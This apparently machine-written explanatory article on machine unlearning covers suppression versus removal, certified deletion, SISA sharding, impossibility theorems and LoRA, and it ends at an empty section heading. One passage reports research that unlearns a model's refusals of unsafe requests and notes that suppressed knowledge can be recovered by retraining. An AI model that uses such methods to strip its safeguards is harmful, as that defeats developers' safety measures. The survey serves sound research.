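# Adding and Removing Knowledge in Neural Networks: Can Early Learning Be Cheaply Forgotten?

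## What it means for a network to forget

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output for each input depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights using examples. When a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", it calculates the answer from billions of weights, many of which also help produce very different answers. The network contains no list of what it has learned, so nobody can look up an item and delete it, as one would in a database. Machine unlearning is the study of other ways to remove learned material from a trained model, preferably without training a new one from the beginning.

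Demand for machine unlearning came first from privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) recounts how researchers then asked whether a company could honour such a request without discarding a model also trained on thousands of other people's data. Since the arrival of generative AI, concerns about copyright and hazardous knowledge have added to the demand.

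A network trained only on new material often abruptly loses its performance on the old material, a failure called catastrophic forgetting. It is harder to make a network permanently forget one chosen thing and keep the rest.

### How training changes the weights

Training needs a number for how wrong the network is, and this number is the loss. A language model's loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that in fact comes next in a text. An algorithm called gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. It computes the gradient, which gives for each weight how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose a little, and then moves every weight a small distance the opposite way:

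θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. Training repeats this step many thousands of times, each time on a new batch of text. Each step changes a great many weights at once, and the rule keeps no record of earlier steps, so their effects remain only in the current weights. To try to remove material, developers can reverse the sign so that each step raises the loss on it. This is gradient ascent, the simplest form of unlearning. It does not retrace the original steps, because the weights have changed since then and other knowledge may have come to depend on them.

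Large language models are trained in stages. The first and longest is pretraining, where a model gets most of its knowledge from broad text, mostly from the web. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, pretraining took 90–95% of the computation for the base models. The version with 7 billion weights processed 3.90 trillion of its 4.05 trillion tokens in that stage. *Olmo 3* (2025), which covers the next generation of the family, describes a further stage of "midtraining" on 100 billion selected tokens. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, narrower dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. Developers call fine-tuning and related late steps post-training. According to the International AI Safety Report, as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements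 in capability increasingly come from post-training.

Most of this research uses "early" loosely, to mean any knowledge a model learns in pretraining, before fine-tuning. That includes facts that first appear near the end of pretraining, after the model has learned grammar.

### Three claims that people run together

The idea that networks learn easily and forget badly contains three separate claims:

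1. The cost claim: adding a skill, style or fact to a trained network is cheaper than removing one that it already has.
2. The hiding claim: when developers try to remove knowledge by further training, they mostly make it hard to reach, and it stays in the weights.
3. The age claim: knowledge from early in training is harder to remove than knowledge from late in training.

Any one of these claims could be true while the others are false. If further training erased knowledge completely, but only after a month of computation, the cost claim would be true and the hiding claim false. If further training only hid knowledge, but a developer could go back to an older saved copy of the weights without further computation, the hiding claim would be true, and the cost claim would be false for anything the model learned after that copy was saved. The age claim compares one removal with another, so it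 leaves open how either compares with adding knowledge.

The cost claim is appealing partly because the extra training sometimes adds very little. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) estimate how little in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on the task with access to the model's weights. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so they built working ones by compressing training data, small sets of additional weights or prompts, and took the length of each as an upper bound. They tested school mathematics, translation and instruction following on models with 3 to 32 billion weights. On some of these tasks, programs of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, were enough to adapt the models to strong performance.

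They interpret this to mean that most of the needed information was already in the model. Post-training still mattered in these experiments, since models fresh from pretraining needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best scores, while post-trained models reached the same scores with far shorter ones. But if a kilobyte-sized adaptation mainly brings out what pretraining put in, it is not a good comparison for removing a whole body of pretrained knowledge. A fair test would compare adding and removing the same item.

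The most direct recent comparison of how models forget older and newer knowledge is *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which tested two models that take both images and text. It compared real faces and landmarks, which the models knew from pretraining, with invented identities and landmarks, which they learned through fine-tuning. Under the same unlearning method and settings, performance on the fine-tuned items fell sharply within the first pass through the data, while performance on the pretrained items declined much more slowly.

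That result is consistent with the age claim but does not establish it. A model has probably seen a real landmark not only earlier than an invented one but also far more often and in more varied contexts, and Chew and colleagues note that pretrained knowledge is entangled with other useful knowledge. Difficulty may also vary for reasons unrelated to age. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) presents a score that predicts which training samples will be hard to unlearn. The score is computed before unlearning from the model's internal circuits (the connected parts that carry out a computation). Across five unlearning methods, sets of samples scored as hard lowered unlearning effectiveness by 14.1 points, and sets scored as easy raised it by 3.3. A clean test of the age claim has to hold the material and its frequency fixed and vary only when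 the network learns it.

### Four things one might want to remove

Requests for removal aim at different things, and success at one can leave another untouched.

The narrowest target for removal is the influence of a single training example. Bogen and colleagues use the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567". Its influence is gone when the weights are as they would be if that sentence had never been in the training data. A fact is a wider target because many documents may contain it. The World Health Organization's founding date, 1948, appears on countless web pages, so deleting one of them from the training data changes almost nothing. A capability, such as mathematical reasoning, arises from patterns across a great deal of text, and no one can list the examples responsible for it. A disposition is a tendency to behave in some way, such as a chatbot's habit of agreeing with whatever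 the user believes. A model can lose this habit and still be able to write flattery when asked, so removing the disposition does not require removing the capability.

Confusing these targets leads to false expectations. A model retrained from scratch without certain examples may still produce what those examples contained. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator whose makers kept unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse out of its training data. It could still generate an image for the prompt "Mickey Mouse" because some personal photographs in the data showed the character. Removing data more broadly can also destroy much that people wanted the model to keep. To make sure that a model cannot draw Spiderman, for example, one might delete everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue.

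### Suppression and removal

Suppose a language model used to give 1948 as the founding year of the World Health Organization. A developer applies an unlearning method, and the model stops giving the year. Someone else then briefly trains the model on unrelated text that mentions neither the organisation nor the date, and the model answers 1948 again. The year must therefore have been in the weights all along. The developer had suppressed it, making it hard to reach, rather than removed it from the weights.

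*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024), the source of the date example, offers a strict test for removal. The test compares the actual model with a hypothetical one, trained on data from a world where the organisation began in 1949. If unlearning really removes the fact, the two models' weights should not differ in any predictable way afterwards. The test makes sense only for facts that can't be worked out from other knowledge, which is why the example uses two neighbouring years.

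Unlearned knowledge can return after brief training. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that training on unrelated data could restore almost all of the performance that two unlearning methods had removed. Deeb and Roger retrained models on the years of some historical events and found that knowledge of other events' years also returned, even though knowing one year in the set doesn't help anyone guess another.

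Such tests are better at exposing suppression than at confirming removal. If the knowledge returns, the network still held it, provided the retraining could not have supplied the answer by itself. If it does not return, it may be gone, or the test may have been too weak to recover it. Other ways of extracting knowledge must also be unable to supply the answer themselves. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), describes attacks that adjust the numerical form of a model's input until a wanted answer appears. These attacks can produce text that the model has never seen, so their success does not show that the answer was in the weights.

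Ren and colleagues divide unlearning methods into those that aim to remove knowledge and those that aim only to suppress it, but argue that the main removal methods, gradient ascent and its relatives, suppress it in practice. Part of their evidence is that when researchers put a question about forgotten material next to one about material the model should have kept, the model could no longer answer the second question either. On this account, the unlearned model still detects the forgotten topic, and detecting it triggers poor answers.

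Matching outputs can be misleading even when no one tries to recover the old knowledge. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares unlearning methods of the kind used on image classifiers with retraining from scratch. It examines the networks' representations, the patterns of internal activity that encode an input. The unlearning methods moved the representations of the forget set (the material to remove) in roughly the right direction, but these remained substantially less similar to a retrained network's than a second retrained network's were. This gap shows that an unlearned network can differ from one that never learned the material, though it does not show that the old knowledge is recoverable.

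Bogen and colleagues use "suppression" differently, to mean anything that keeps content out of a system's outputs, including a filter outside the model. Here, it means that knowledge remains in the weights but is hard to reach. Ren and colleagues point out that suppression may be enough for many commercial products. It offers much less protection once a developer publishes the weights, because anyone with a suitable computer can then train the model further and may recover the knowledge.

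### Savings

A way to measure memory that no longer shows in performance is older than computers. In 1885 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments in which, as *Mathematical modeling of human memory* describes, he was his own only subject. He memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and then measured how long he took to learn the same lists again. The share of the original effort that he was spared is called savings:

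savings = (N₁ − N₂) / N₁

where N₁ is the effort of learning the material the first time and N₂ the effort of relearning it to the same standard. If a network needs 100 training steps to learn a set of facts and, after forgetting them, 20 steps to relearn them, savings are (100 − 20) / 100, or 80%. Savings of zero mean that the first learning left no useful trace, and savings of 100% mean that the learner had forgotten nothing. Ebbinghaus's own savings after a day were about 34%.

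Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, show when savings measure the fraction of a memory that survives a delay. Suppose that a memory's strength grows in proportion to effort, at a rate r, and that a fraction f of it survives the delay. Learning to the standard first takes effort N₁, which produces a strength of rN₁. At relearning, f·rN₁ remains and new effort N₂ supplies the rest, so rN₁ = f·rN₁ + rN₂. Dividing by rN₁ and rearranging gives (N₁ − N₂) / N₁ = f. Savings then equal the surviving fraction, regardless of the memory's initial strength.

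Neural networks generally do not learn in this proportional way, because the loss tends to fall fast at first and slowly later. Savings of 80% are therefore good evidence that some knowledge survived, but they do not mean that 80% of it did. Ebbinghaus practised for a long time before his experiments because people get better at learning syllable lists in general, and a pretrained model may likewise learn any list of facts quickly. Relearning time therefore needs a baseline, such as the time the same model takes to learn similar material it has not seen before. Deeb and Roger consider the lack of a reliable baseline the main weakness of relearning time as a test. They add that some methods deliberately slow later fine-tuning, which would lower savings without removing any knowledge.

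### What "cheap" can refer to

A forgetting method can have at least four drawbacks, and one can be small while another is large. An output filter, for example, needs little computation and doesn't affect the model's other abilities, but it removes no knowledge from the network.

People usually call forgetting cheap if it takes little computation. Researchers judge other methods against retraining from scratch without the forget set, which for the smaller OLMo 2 model would mean processing about four trillion tokens again. A developer could collect many deletion requests and handle them in one retraining run, which would spread the computation across the requests but not eliminate it.

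Old data can be just as scarce. Retraining requires all the training data except the forget set. Most methods that use less compute still require at least a retain set, a sample of the material on which the model must still perform well. They lower the loss on this set while raising it on the forget set. Ren and colleagues object that some benchmarks supply a retain set that closely resembles the forget set, which makes the side effects look milder than they would be for a developer who doesn't know in advance what people will ask to have removed.

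Ren and colleagues consider damage to other abilities the most serious obstacle to using unlearning in practice. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) treats retention as the primary goal and forgetting as a secondary one, to be pursued only where it does no harm. On one of the models that Chew and colleagues tested, for example, plain gradient ascent cut the score for written answers about the target concepts from 70.5 to 19.3, but it also cut the score for concepts that the model should have kept from 68.8 to 19.5.

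Chew and colleagues also argue that removing pretrained knowledge must do some damage. If their assumptions hold and the score on the target has to fall by γ, then the score on other concepts falls by at least μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K, a positive amount, where μ, K and ε₀ are constants from the proof. For fine-tuned knowledge the damage can be zero, but this is close to obvious, since a developer who still has the weights from before the fine-tuning can return to them.

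The difficulty that is easiest to overlook is proving that the removal worked. A developer who retrains from scratch can show that the material was not in the training data, but one who changes an existing model can only test it. For large language models, Ren and colleagues found neither a theory that guarantees removal nor a conclusive experimental way to verify it.

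## Theory: what deletion requires and when it can be cheap

Researchers can prove that a deletion has worked in some models much simpler than a language model. Their proofs start from an exact definition of deletion.

### Defining deletion

The term "machine unlearning" comes from Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015). They judged a deletion by its completeness (how closely the resulting system matches one retrained without the data) and its timeliness (how much faster it is than retraining). They measured completeness as the percentage of test inputs on which the two systems make the same prediction. One system they tested, a spam filter for social networks, scored 99.4%.

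Chance complicates the comparison. A neural network starts from random weights and sees its data in random order, so two retraining runs on identical data produce two different networks. Cao and Yang therefore accepted agreement with any one of the systems that retraining could have produced. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, gave a stricter definition, which compares probabilities. Write Train(D) for the model that a training procedure produces from a dataset D, and D₋ᵢ for the dataset without example i. Deletion is exact if

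Delete(D, Train(D), i) =ᵈ Train(D₋ᵢ)

where =ᵈ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. If someone trained a thousand models and deleted the example from each, and trained another thousand without it, no statistical test could tell the two collections apart. This is exact unlearning. Retraining from scratch always satisfies the definition, so, as Ginart and colleagues point out, the difficulty is entirely one of computation.

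Approximate unlearning allows a small difference. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, adapted the idea from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect a result. Their "ε-certified removal" requires, for every set T of possible models, that

e^(−ε) ≤ P(deletion gives a model in T) / P(retraining gives a model in T) ≤ e^ε

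With ε = 0, this is exact unlearning. With ε = 0.1, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% more likely after deletion than after retraining, and with ε = 1, an outcome can be up to about 2.7 times as likely. A looser version allows this limit to be exceeded with a small probability δ.

Weights can be very close to those of a retrained model and still show that a deleted example was used in training. In a case described by Guo and colleagues, each training example affects its own weight, which stays at exactly zero if the example is absent. If deletion shrinks this weight to 0.001, the model is very close to the retrained one, but anyone who sees the 0.001 knows that the example was there. Guo and colleagues therefore add random noise during training to mask such small residues.

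A model trained with differential privacy already meets the approximate definition, because no single example had much influence on it, so deleting an example can require no change to the model. Guo and colleagues note that most such models lose a good deal of accuracy. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) object that each example's influence is small but never zero, and that a model could not learn if every example had zero influence.

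### When removing costs the same as adding

Take a model that stores only an average and a count. Its data are 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the average is 5 and the count is 4. To remove the 8, multiply 5 by 4 to get the total of 20, subtract 8 and divide by 3, which gives 4. To add the 8 back, multiply 4 by 3, add 8 and divide by 4, which gives 5. Both are the same one-line update:

new average = (n × old average ± x) / (n ± 1)

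with plus for adding and minus for removing. It makes no difference whether the 8 came first or last. So neither the cost claim nor the age claim is a law of learning in general.

Cao and Yang built a general method on this observation. Many learning algorithms need only a few sums computed from the data, so a developer can save those sums with the model and later subtract one example's contribution. A naive Bayes classifier, for example, needs only counts of how often each feature appears with each label. In a detector of malicious web scripts, deletion took less than a second, while retraining took more than a day. The time saved depends on the size of the dataset. For a detector of malicious PDFs trained on 65 files, deleting an example took 156 milliseconds and retraining took 157.

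Ridge regression extends the same arithmetic to models with many weights. It predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs, with a penalty of strength λ that keeps the weights small. The best weights are

w = C⁻¹b, where C = XᵀX + λI and b = Xᵀy

Here each row of X holds the inputs of one example, y holds the correct answers and I is the identity matrix. An example with inputs x and answer y contributes xxᵀ to C and yx to b. Since xxᵀ is built from a single vector, it is a rank-one matrix, and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse without starting again:

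(C ± xxᵀ)⁻¹ = C⁻¹ ∓ (C⁻¹xxᵀC⁻¹) / (1 ± xᵀC⁻¹x)

The upper signs are for adding the example and the lower signs are for removing it. Both updates take on the order of d² operations, regardless of the size of the dataset.

Deleting an example from a ridge regression takes little computation, even though every weight can depend on every example. Shared weights alone therefore do not make deletion computationally demanding. An example's contribution to C and b does not depend on the other examples, so a developer can recompute it at any time and subtract it.

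Logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no answer, lacks this property, but its loss is convex: it has the shape of a bowl with a single lowest point. (The usual penalty on large weights makes sure of that.) Removing one example shifts the bowl slightly. Guo and colleagues estimate where the new lowest point lies with one step of Newton's method,

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

where w* are the current weights, Δ is the deleted example's contribution to the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. For least-squares regression the step lands exactly on the retrained weights. For logistic regression it leaves a small error, which the noise added in training has to cover. These errors accumulate over successive deletions, and once they exceed a preset budget, the developer has to retrain.

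For a classifier of handwritten digits, one removal took 0.04 seconds, while retraining took 15.6 seconds. Oddly shaped digits had the largest effect on the weights and were the hardest to remove, while typical ones were easy. Extra Newton steps can reduce the error sharply. In simulations of ridge logistic regression, *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) found that the error shrank in proportion to p^(−0.5) after one step, where p is the number of weights, and p^(−1.5) after two. Making the model 100 times larger would make the error 10 times smaller with one step and 1,000 times smaller with two.

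Guo and colleagues also tested a classifier of scenes in photographs, trained on a million images. It could handle more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining, but supporting that many reduced its accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Only its final, linear layer learned from those images. The features came from a network that others had trained on a billion public Instagram images, which the guarantee did not cover. Deletion took little compute for what the system learned last, on the assumption that nobody would ask to remove anything from the pretraining.

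### When removing is harder than adding

A different simple learner, described in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026), does show the asymmetry. It places a boundary at the smallest positive example in its data, so the boundary is 3 whether the positive examples are 3, 7 and 9 or 3, 40 and 60. Adding a new positive example, 1, takes a single comparison and moves the boundary to 1 in both cases. Deleting the 3 should move it to 7 in the first case and to 40 in the second, but the learner can't work out which from the boundary alone, because training didn't keep the next-smallest example.

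They call deletion "forget-only" if it uses only the trained model and the examples to delete. Their impossibility proof generalizes the boundary example. Suppose N datasets all lead to the same trained model, but retraining after the same deletion would lead to N clearly different models. A forget-only procedure receives identical inputs in all N cases, so its output distribution must be the same in all of them. The probabilities it assigns to the N targets can add up to at most 1, so at least one target gets no more than 1/N. Retraining would reach that target almost every time, so the ratio between the two probabilities is about N, which forces ε to be at least about log N.

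If the targets lie far enough apart, two datasets are enough to make the guarantee too weak to be useful. Radić and colleagues show that for one form of the support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible gap, no useful forget-only procedure can keep ε below any fixed limit for all datasets, even when it deletes only one example at a time.

They also calculate how much a model would have to store to avoid the problem. For the boundary learner with n examples drawn from N possible values, the ordinary model stores about log(N/n) bits of information about its data. Supporting up to m deletions takes on the order of m·log(N/n) bits, provided that n is at least 2m. With 1,000 examples from a million possible values, the ordinary model stores about 10 bits, while a model that must support 100 deletions needs on the order of 1,000 bits.

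This matters for language models because plain gradient ascent is a forget-only method. The proof concerns the worst case over all datasets, so it does not show that gradient ascent must fail on language models. Whether the obstacle arises also depends on the learner, and a model that stores its whole training set avoids it. Large networks memorise part of their data, but the theorem doesn't settle whether they memorise the part that unlearning needs. A developer who kept the data could also avoid the obstacle by looking up the next-smallest example.

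Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, take the opposite approach and have the system store less. They consider the usual definition of unlearning too strict because it protects against an attacker who may know all the remaining data. Their definition protects only against an attacker who can obtain what the system has stored. Their algorithm for linear classification learns from a selected part of the data, so there is less to undo. This relies on the weaker definition, which may be reasonable for privacy but would not help a developer who wants to remove a capability.

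There is also a limit on how many examples can be deleted from a model. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) defines "deletion capacity" as the largest number of examples that a certified procedure can delete while keeping the model's excess error on new data within a chosen bound. In *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, Huang and Canonne (2023) worked out the exact capacity of methods based on differential privacy, which falls as the number of weights, d, grows. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) proves that another approach can avoid this decline when the deleted examples resemble the rest of the data. The method that previously had the best proven capacity needs memory proportional to d², or about 5 × 10¹⁹ numbers for a model with 7 billion weights.

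### What changes in a deep network

In ridge regression an example makes a fixed contribution, but in a network trained by gradient descent its contribution depends on the weights when the network is trained on it, and those weights depend on all earlier training. Every later step then starts from weights that the example has altered. Bourtoule and colleagues list this among the reasons unlearning is hard for deep networks, along with the randomness of training and the lack of a practical way to measure one example's influence on the weights.

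Cao and Yang anticipated this difficulty. For algorithms that learn in repeated rounds, they proposed subtracting the deleted data's contribution where possible, then continuing to train on the remaining data from the current state. In the PDF detector this took 2.4 rounds on average, compared with 42 for retraining. If an algorithm always converges to the same state, the result exactly matches retraining. This is not guaranteed for deep networks, because their loss is not convex. It has many low points, and which one a network reaches depends on its starting weights and the order of its data. Continued training may settle in a low point near the old weights that retraining would rarely reach.

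Even with a convex loss, a model can depend on its training history if training stops early. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each number it trains on. (This is gradient descent on the loss (θ − x)²/2 with a step size of ½.) Training on 4 and then 8 moves the weight from 0 to 2 to 5, while training on 8 and then 4 moves it from 0 to 4, where it stays. Training only on 4 would leave it at 2, so deleting the 8 should return either model to 2. One step of gradient ascent on the 8 moves the weight away from 8 by half the distance between them. This takes the second model from 4 to 2, as required, but takes the first only from 5 to 3.5. The gap between the two models widens from 1 to 1.5, and each further step multiplies it by 1.5.

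### Retrain equivalence after several stages

Yu, He and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this effect in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. "Retrain equivalence" means that the unlearned model makes nearly the same predictions as one retrained without the forget set. The paper studies "local" unlearning, which uses only gradients computed on the forget set and no information about how the model was trained.

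Their theorem concerns linear regression with more weights than the data can determine. One model trains on dataset A and then on B, the other on B and then on A, and each stage includes a penalty for moving away from the previous weights. The two models end with different weights. Both then undergo t steps of gradient ascent on the same forget set, after which the difference between their weights is

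Δθₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δθ₀

where Δθ₀ is the difference before unlearning and M is a matrix computed from the inputs in the forget set and the step size. Along directions that the forget set involves, multiplying by (I + M) enlarges the difference every time, so the models' predictions move apart exponentially. Once they are far enough apart, they cannot both be close to the same retrained model.

The theorem proves less than the paper's title suggests. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set without limit, so it ruins any model if it runs long enough, whatever the model's history. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that long runs lead to collapse, and they rely on experiments to show what happens in the first steps. The theorem also assumes that all models share one retrained model as their target. If retraining kept each model's own order of stages, there could be two targets, and two models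 that differ could each match their own.

The experiments avoid that last objection. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on four datasets: general instructions, facts about invented authors, school mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals came first, second, third or last, while the other three datasets stayed in the same order. The four training histories are therefore identical without the refusals and share the same retraining target. Yu and colleagues unlearned the refusals using gradient ascent and two gentler variants of it. The four versions of a model diverged within a few steps. For the larger models, the effect on mathematics accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between histories. They did not compare the results with a retrained model, so the experiments show that at most one history can lead to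 the target, but not how far each result is from it.

One of their findings is evidence against the age claim. Unlearning was usually slowest when the model had learned the refusals last. For the Llama model with 8 billion weights, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of refusals by 14.9 when they had come first and by only 2.9 when they had come last. By the paper's scores, the most recent material was the slowest to unlearn in 13 of 15 combinations of model and method, although the text mentions only one exception. A plausible reason is that later training had already weakened the older refusals. These experiments involved only fine-tuning, so they provide little evidence about knowledge from pretraining.

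Training history also affected how far forgetting spread. Yu and colleagues taught a smaller Llama model two wordings of the same unwanted answer, in six training orders, and then unlearned one wording. Only that wording became less likely in four of the orders, but both did in the other two. The same method can therefore suppress either a particular wording or the meaning behind it, depending on the order of training.

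These results cover unlearning that uses only gradients from the forget set. Yu and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that use retained data, change the original training to prepare for deletion, or come with certified guarantees. Many unlearning methods for language models use a retain set, so the theorem does not apply to them.

### Preparing for deletion in advance

A developer who expects deletion requests can organise training around them. The best-known scheme is SISA, which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced in *Machine Unlearning*. The letters stand for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

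1. Divide the training data at random into separate parts, called shards, so that each example is in exactly one.
2. Train a separate model on each shard and exchange nothing between the models.
3. Within each shard, divide the data into slices. Train on slice 1 and save the weights, continue on slices 1 and 2 together and save again, and so on until the model has trained on the whole shard.
4. To answer a question, put it to all the models and take a majority vote.
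5. To delete an example, find its shard and slice, go back to the weights saved just before that slice, and train again from there without the example.

The result is exact unlearning, because the final models come from a training process that never used the deleted example.

With 20 equal shards, one deletion requires retraining on 5% of the data, but the savings shrink quickly as requests accumulate. A random deletion misses a given shard with probability 0.95, so 20 deletions all miss it with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the developer collects 20 requests and handles them together, it must therefore retrain on about 64% of the data on average. Handling them one at a time takes 20 retraining runs on 5% of the data each, which is as much data in total as one full run. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once there are about three times as many requests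 as shards.

With slicing, the amount of retraining depends on when the model learned the example. Suppose there are 50 slices and each stage makes the same number of passes through its data. Stage 1 then takes 1 unit of compute, stage 2 takes 2, and stage 50 takes 50, for a total of 1,275. Deleting an example from the last slice means repeating only stage 50, or 3.9% of the shard's training, while deleting one from the first slice means repeating all of it. The average over all slices is 67%. Early learning takes more compute to remove here, but only because the developer has to go back further, and the example may have affected the network no more than any other.

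Bourtoule and colleagues tested 20 shards of 50 slices each. The speed-ups in the table are relative to retraining from scratch.

| Dataset | Deletion requests | Speed-up | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times | under 2 points |
| SVHN (house numbers in photographs) | 18 | 2.45 times | under 2 points |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

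The ImageNet figure is for top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right category is among the model's five best guesses. The accuracy loss is large because each model is trained on a twentieth of the data, which leaves few examples per category. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the loss to about 2 points with transfer learning, starting the models from a network already trained on other data. As with the scene classifier of Guo and colleagues, deletion then takes little compute only for data learned after pretraining.

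With 20 shards of 50 slices each, this method also requires storing about 1,000 sets of weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes, so 1,000 copies would fill 14 terabytes. Every question would have to go through all 20 models.

Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, report that versions of SISA for language models mostly apply to further training of a pretrained model. Some train and save only small added components, which greatly reduces storage. These methods don't help with a model whose training is already complete, because the saved states have to exist before the deletion request arrives.

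### Why weights alone cannot prove a deletion

A company cannot prove that it has deleted someone's data by handing over its model's weights, because different data can produce the same weights, according to Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. For example, the one-weight model from above moves halfway towards 6 whether it trains on 4 and 8 together, which average 6, or on 6 alone. A company that had used the 8 could therefore present a training record that contains only the 6, and the final weight would match the record. Thudi and colleagues call substitutes like this 6 "forging examples".

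This is a problem for the definition as well as for the auditor. If the same weights could have come from data without the 8, then in one sense the model already is a model "trained without the 8", and there is nothing left to delete. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the field has to reconsider what unlearning means, for instance by restricting the training process so that forging examples are harder to find. The definition by Ginart and colleagues is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares the distributions of models that two procedures produce. But one set of weights is only a single draw from such a distribution, so an auditor would have to check how the company carried out the deletion. The argument does not protect a company whose model still recites the deleted text, because the recitation is evidence against the company regardless of what the record contains.

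### What the theorems leave open about large models

Almost all of these results concern deleting training examples, but many requests are to delete facts or capabilities. The guarantees weaken when a fact appears in many documents. Under differential privacy, the limits for single examples add up across a group, so an ε of 0.1 for one document becomes an ε of 1,000 for 10,000 documents. An outcome could then be up to e¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely with those documents as without them, which is too loose a bound to be useful.

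For a large language model, the usual comparison with a retrained model is also unavailable. Outside auditors do not have the training data, and Qiu and colleagues consider full retraining generally infeasible at that scale. They therefore redefine the goal as removing the content of the forget set from the model while keeping everything else. Matching a retrained model is not enough to meet this goal, because the retrained model may have learned the same content from other documents.

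The positive results do not extend to these models either. Guo and colleagues state that their method does not support non-convex losses, and its matrix of second derivatives would have d² entries, too many to compute for a model with billions of weights. The impossibility results assume either worst-case datasets or developers who have only the model and the forget set. None of them gives a minimum amount of computation for removing a body of knowledge from a language model when the developer still has the training data and saved copies of the weights, or compares that amount with the computation needed to add the same knowledge. For large networks, that comparison therefore has to be made by experiment.

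## Experiments on adding skills and facts to a trained network

Getting a trained model to use an ability it already has can take very little training, but teaching it unfamiliar facts takes more training and has worse side effects. People call both "adding", so claims about how much training it takes sound simpler than they are.

### Low-rank adaptation

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, so a developer who adapts one model to 100 tasks has to store 100 full-sized models. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them.

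Suppose that one layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix W₀ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 weights. LoRA with a rank of 8 works as follows:

1. Freeze W₀, so that training can't change it.
2. Create a matrix A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, filled with random numbers, and a matrix B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, filled with zeros.
3. For an input x, compute W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x (apart from a constant that scales the second term). Because B starts at zero, the model at first behaves exactly as before.
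4. Train only A and B by gradient descent.

A and B hold 32,768 numbers each, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% as many as the full matrix holds. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general formula as the rank times the total number of inputs and outputs in the layer.

The product BA has the same shape as W₀, so LoRA can change every weight in the layer, but it can't change them independently. With a rank of 1, every row of BA is a multiple of A's only row. If B is the column (1, 2, 3) and A is the row (4, 0, 5), the rows of BA are (4, 0, 5), (8, 0, 10) and (12, 0, 15), so the six numbers in B and A determine all nine entries of BA.

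Hu and colleagues tested LoRA on GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights, by training 4.7 million numbers. LoRA scored 73.4 at turning questions into database queries, and full fine-tuning scored 73.8. At judging whether one sentence follows from another, LoRA scored 91.7 and full fine-tuning scored 89.5. Raising the rank hardly helped. On the database task, the score was 73.4 at rank 1 and 73.5 at rank 64.

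The savings were mostly in storage and memory. At a rank of 4, each new task took 35 megabytes instead of 350 gigabytes, and training needed 350 gigabytes of memory instead of 1.2 terabytes. Computation fell much less, because every input still has to pass through the whole model. Each processor handled 43.1 tokens per second, up from 32.5. The training sets were not tiny either, and the one for the database task had 56,355 examples.

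To find out why such a small correction works, Hu and colleagues compared it with the original weights in one of GPT-3's middle layers. The original matrix had a strength of 0.32 along the directions that the correction used, compared with 0.02 along random directions. The correction had a strength of 6.91, about 21.5 times that of the original matrix along the same directions. They concluded that LoRA amplifies features that the model learned in pretraining but did not emphasise. This is plausible, though a correction so much stronger than the original weights along those directions could also be adding something new. Hu and colleagues did not expect a low rank to work for every task. For a task in a language that pretraining had not covered, they expected retraining the whole model to work better.

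### Intrinsic dimension

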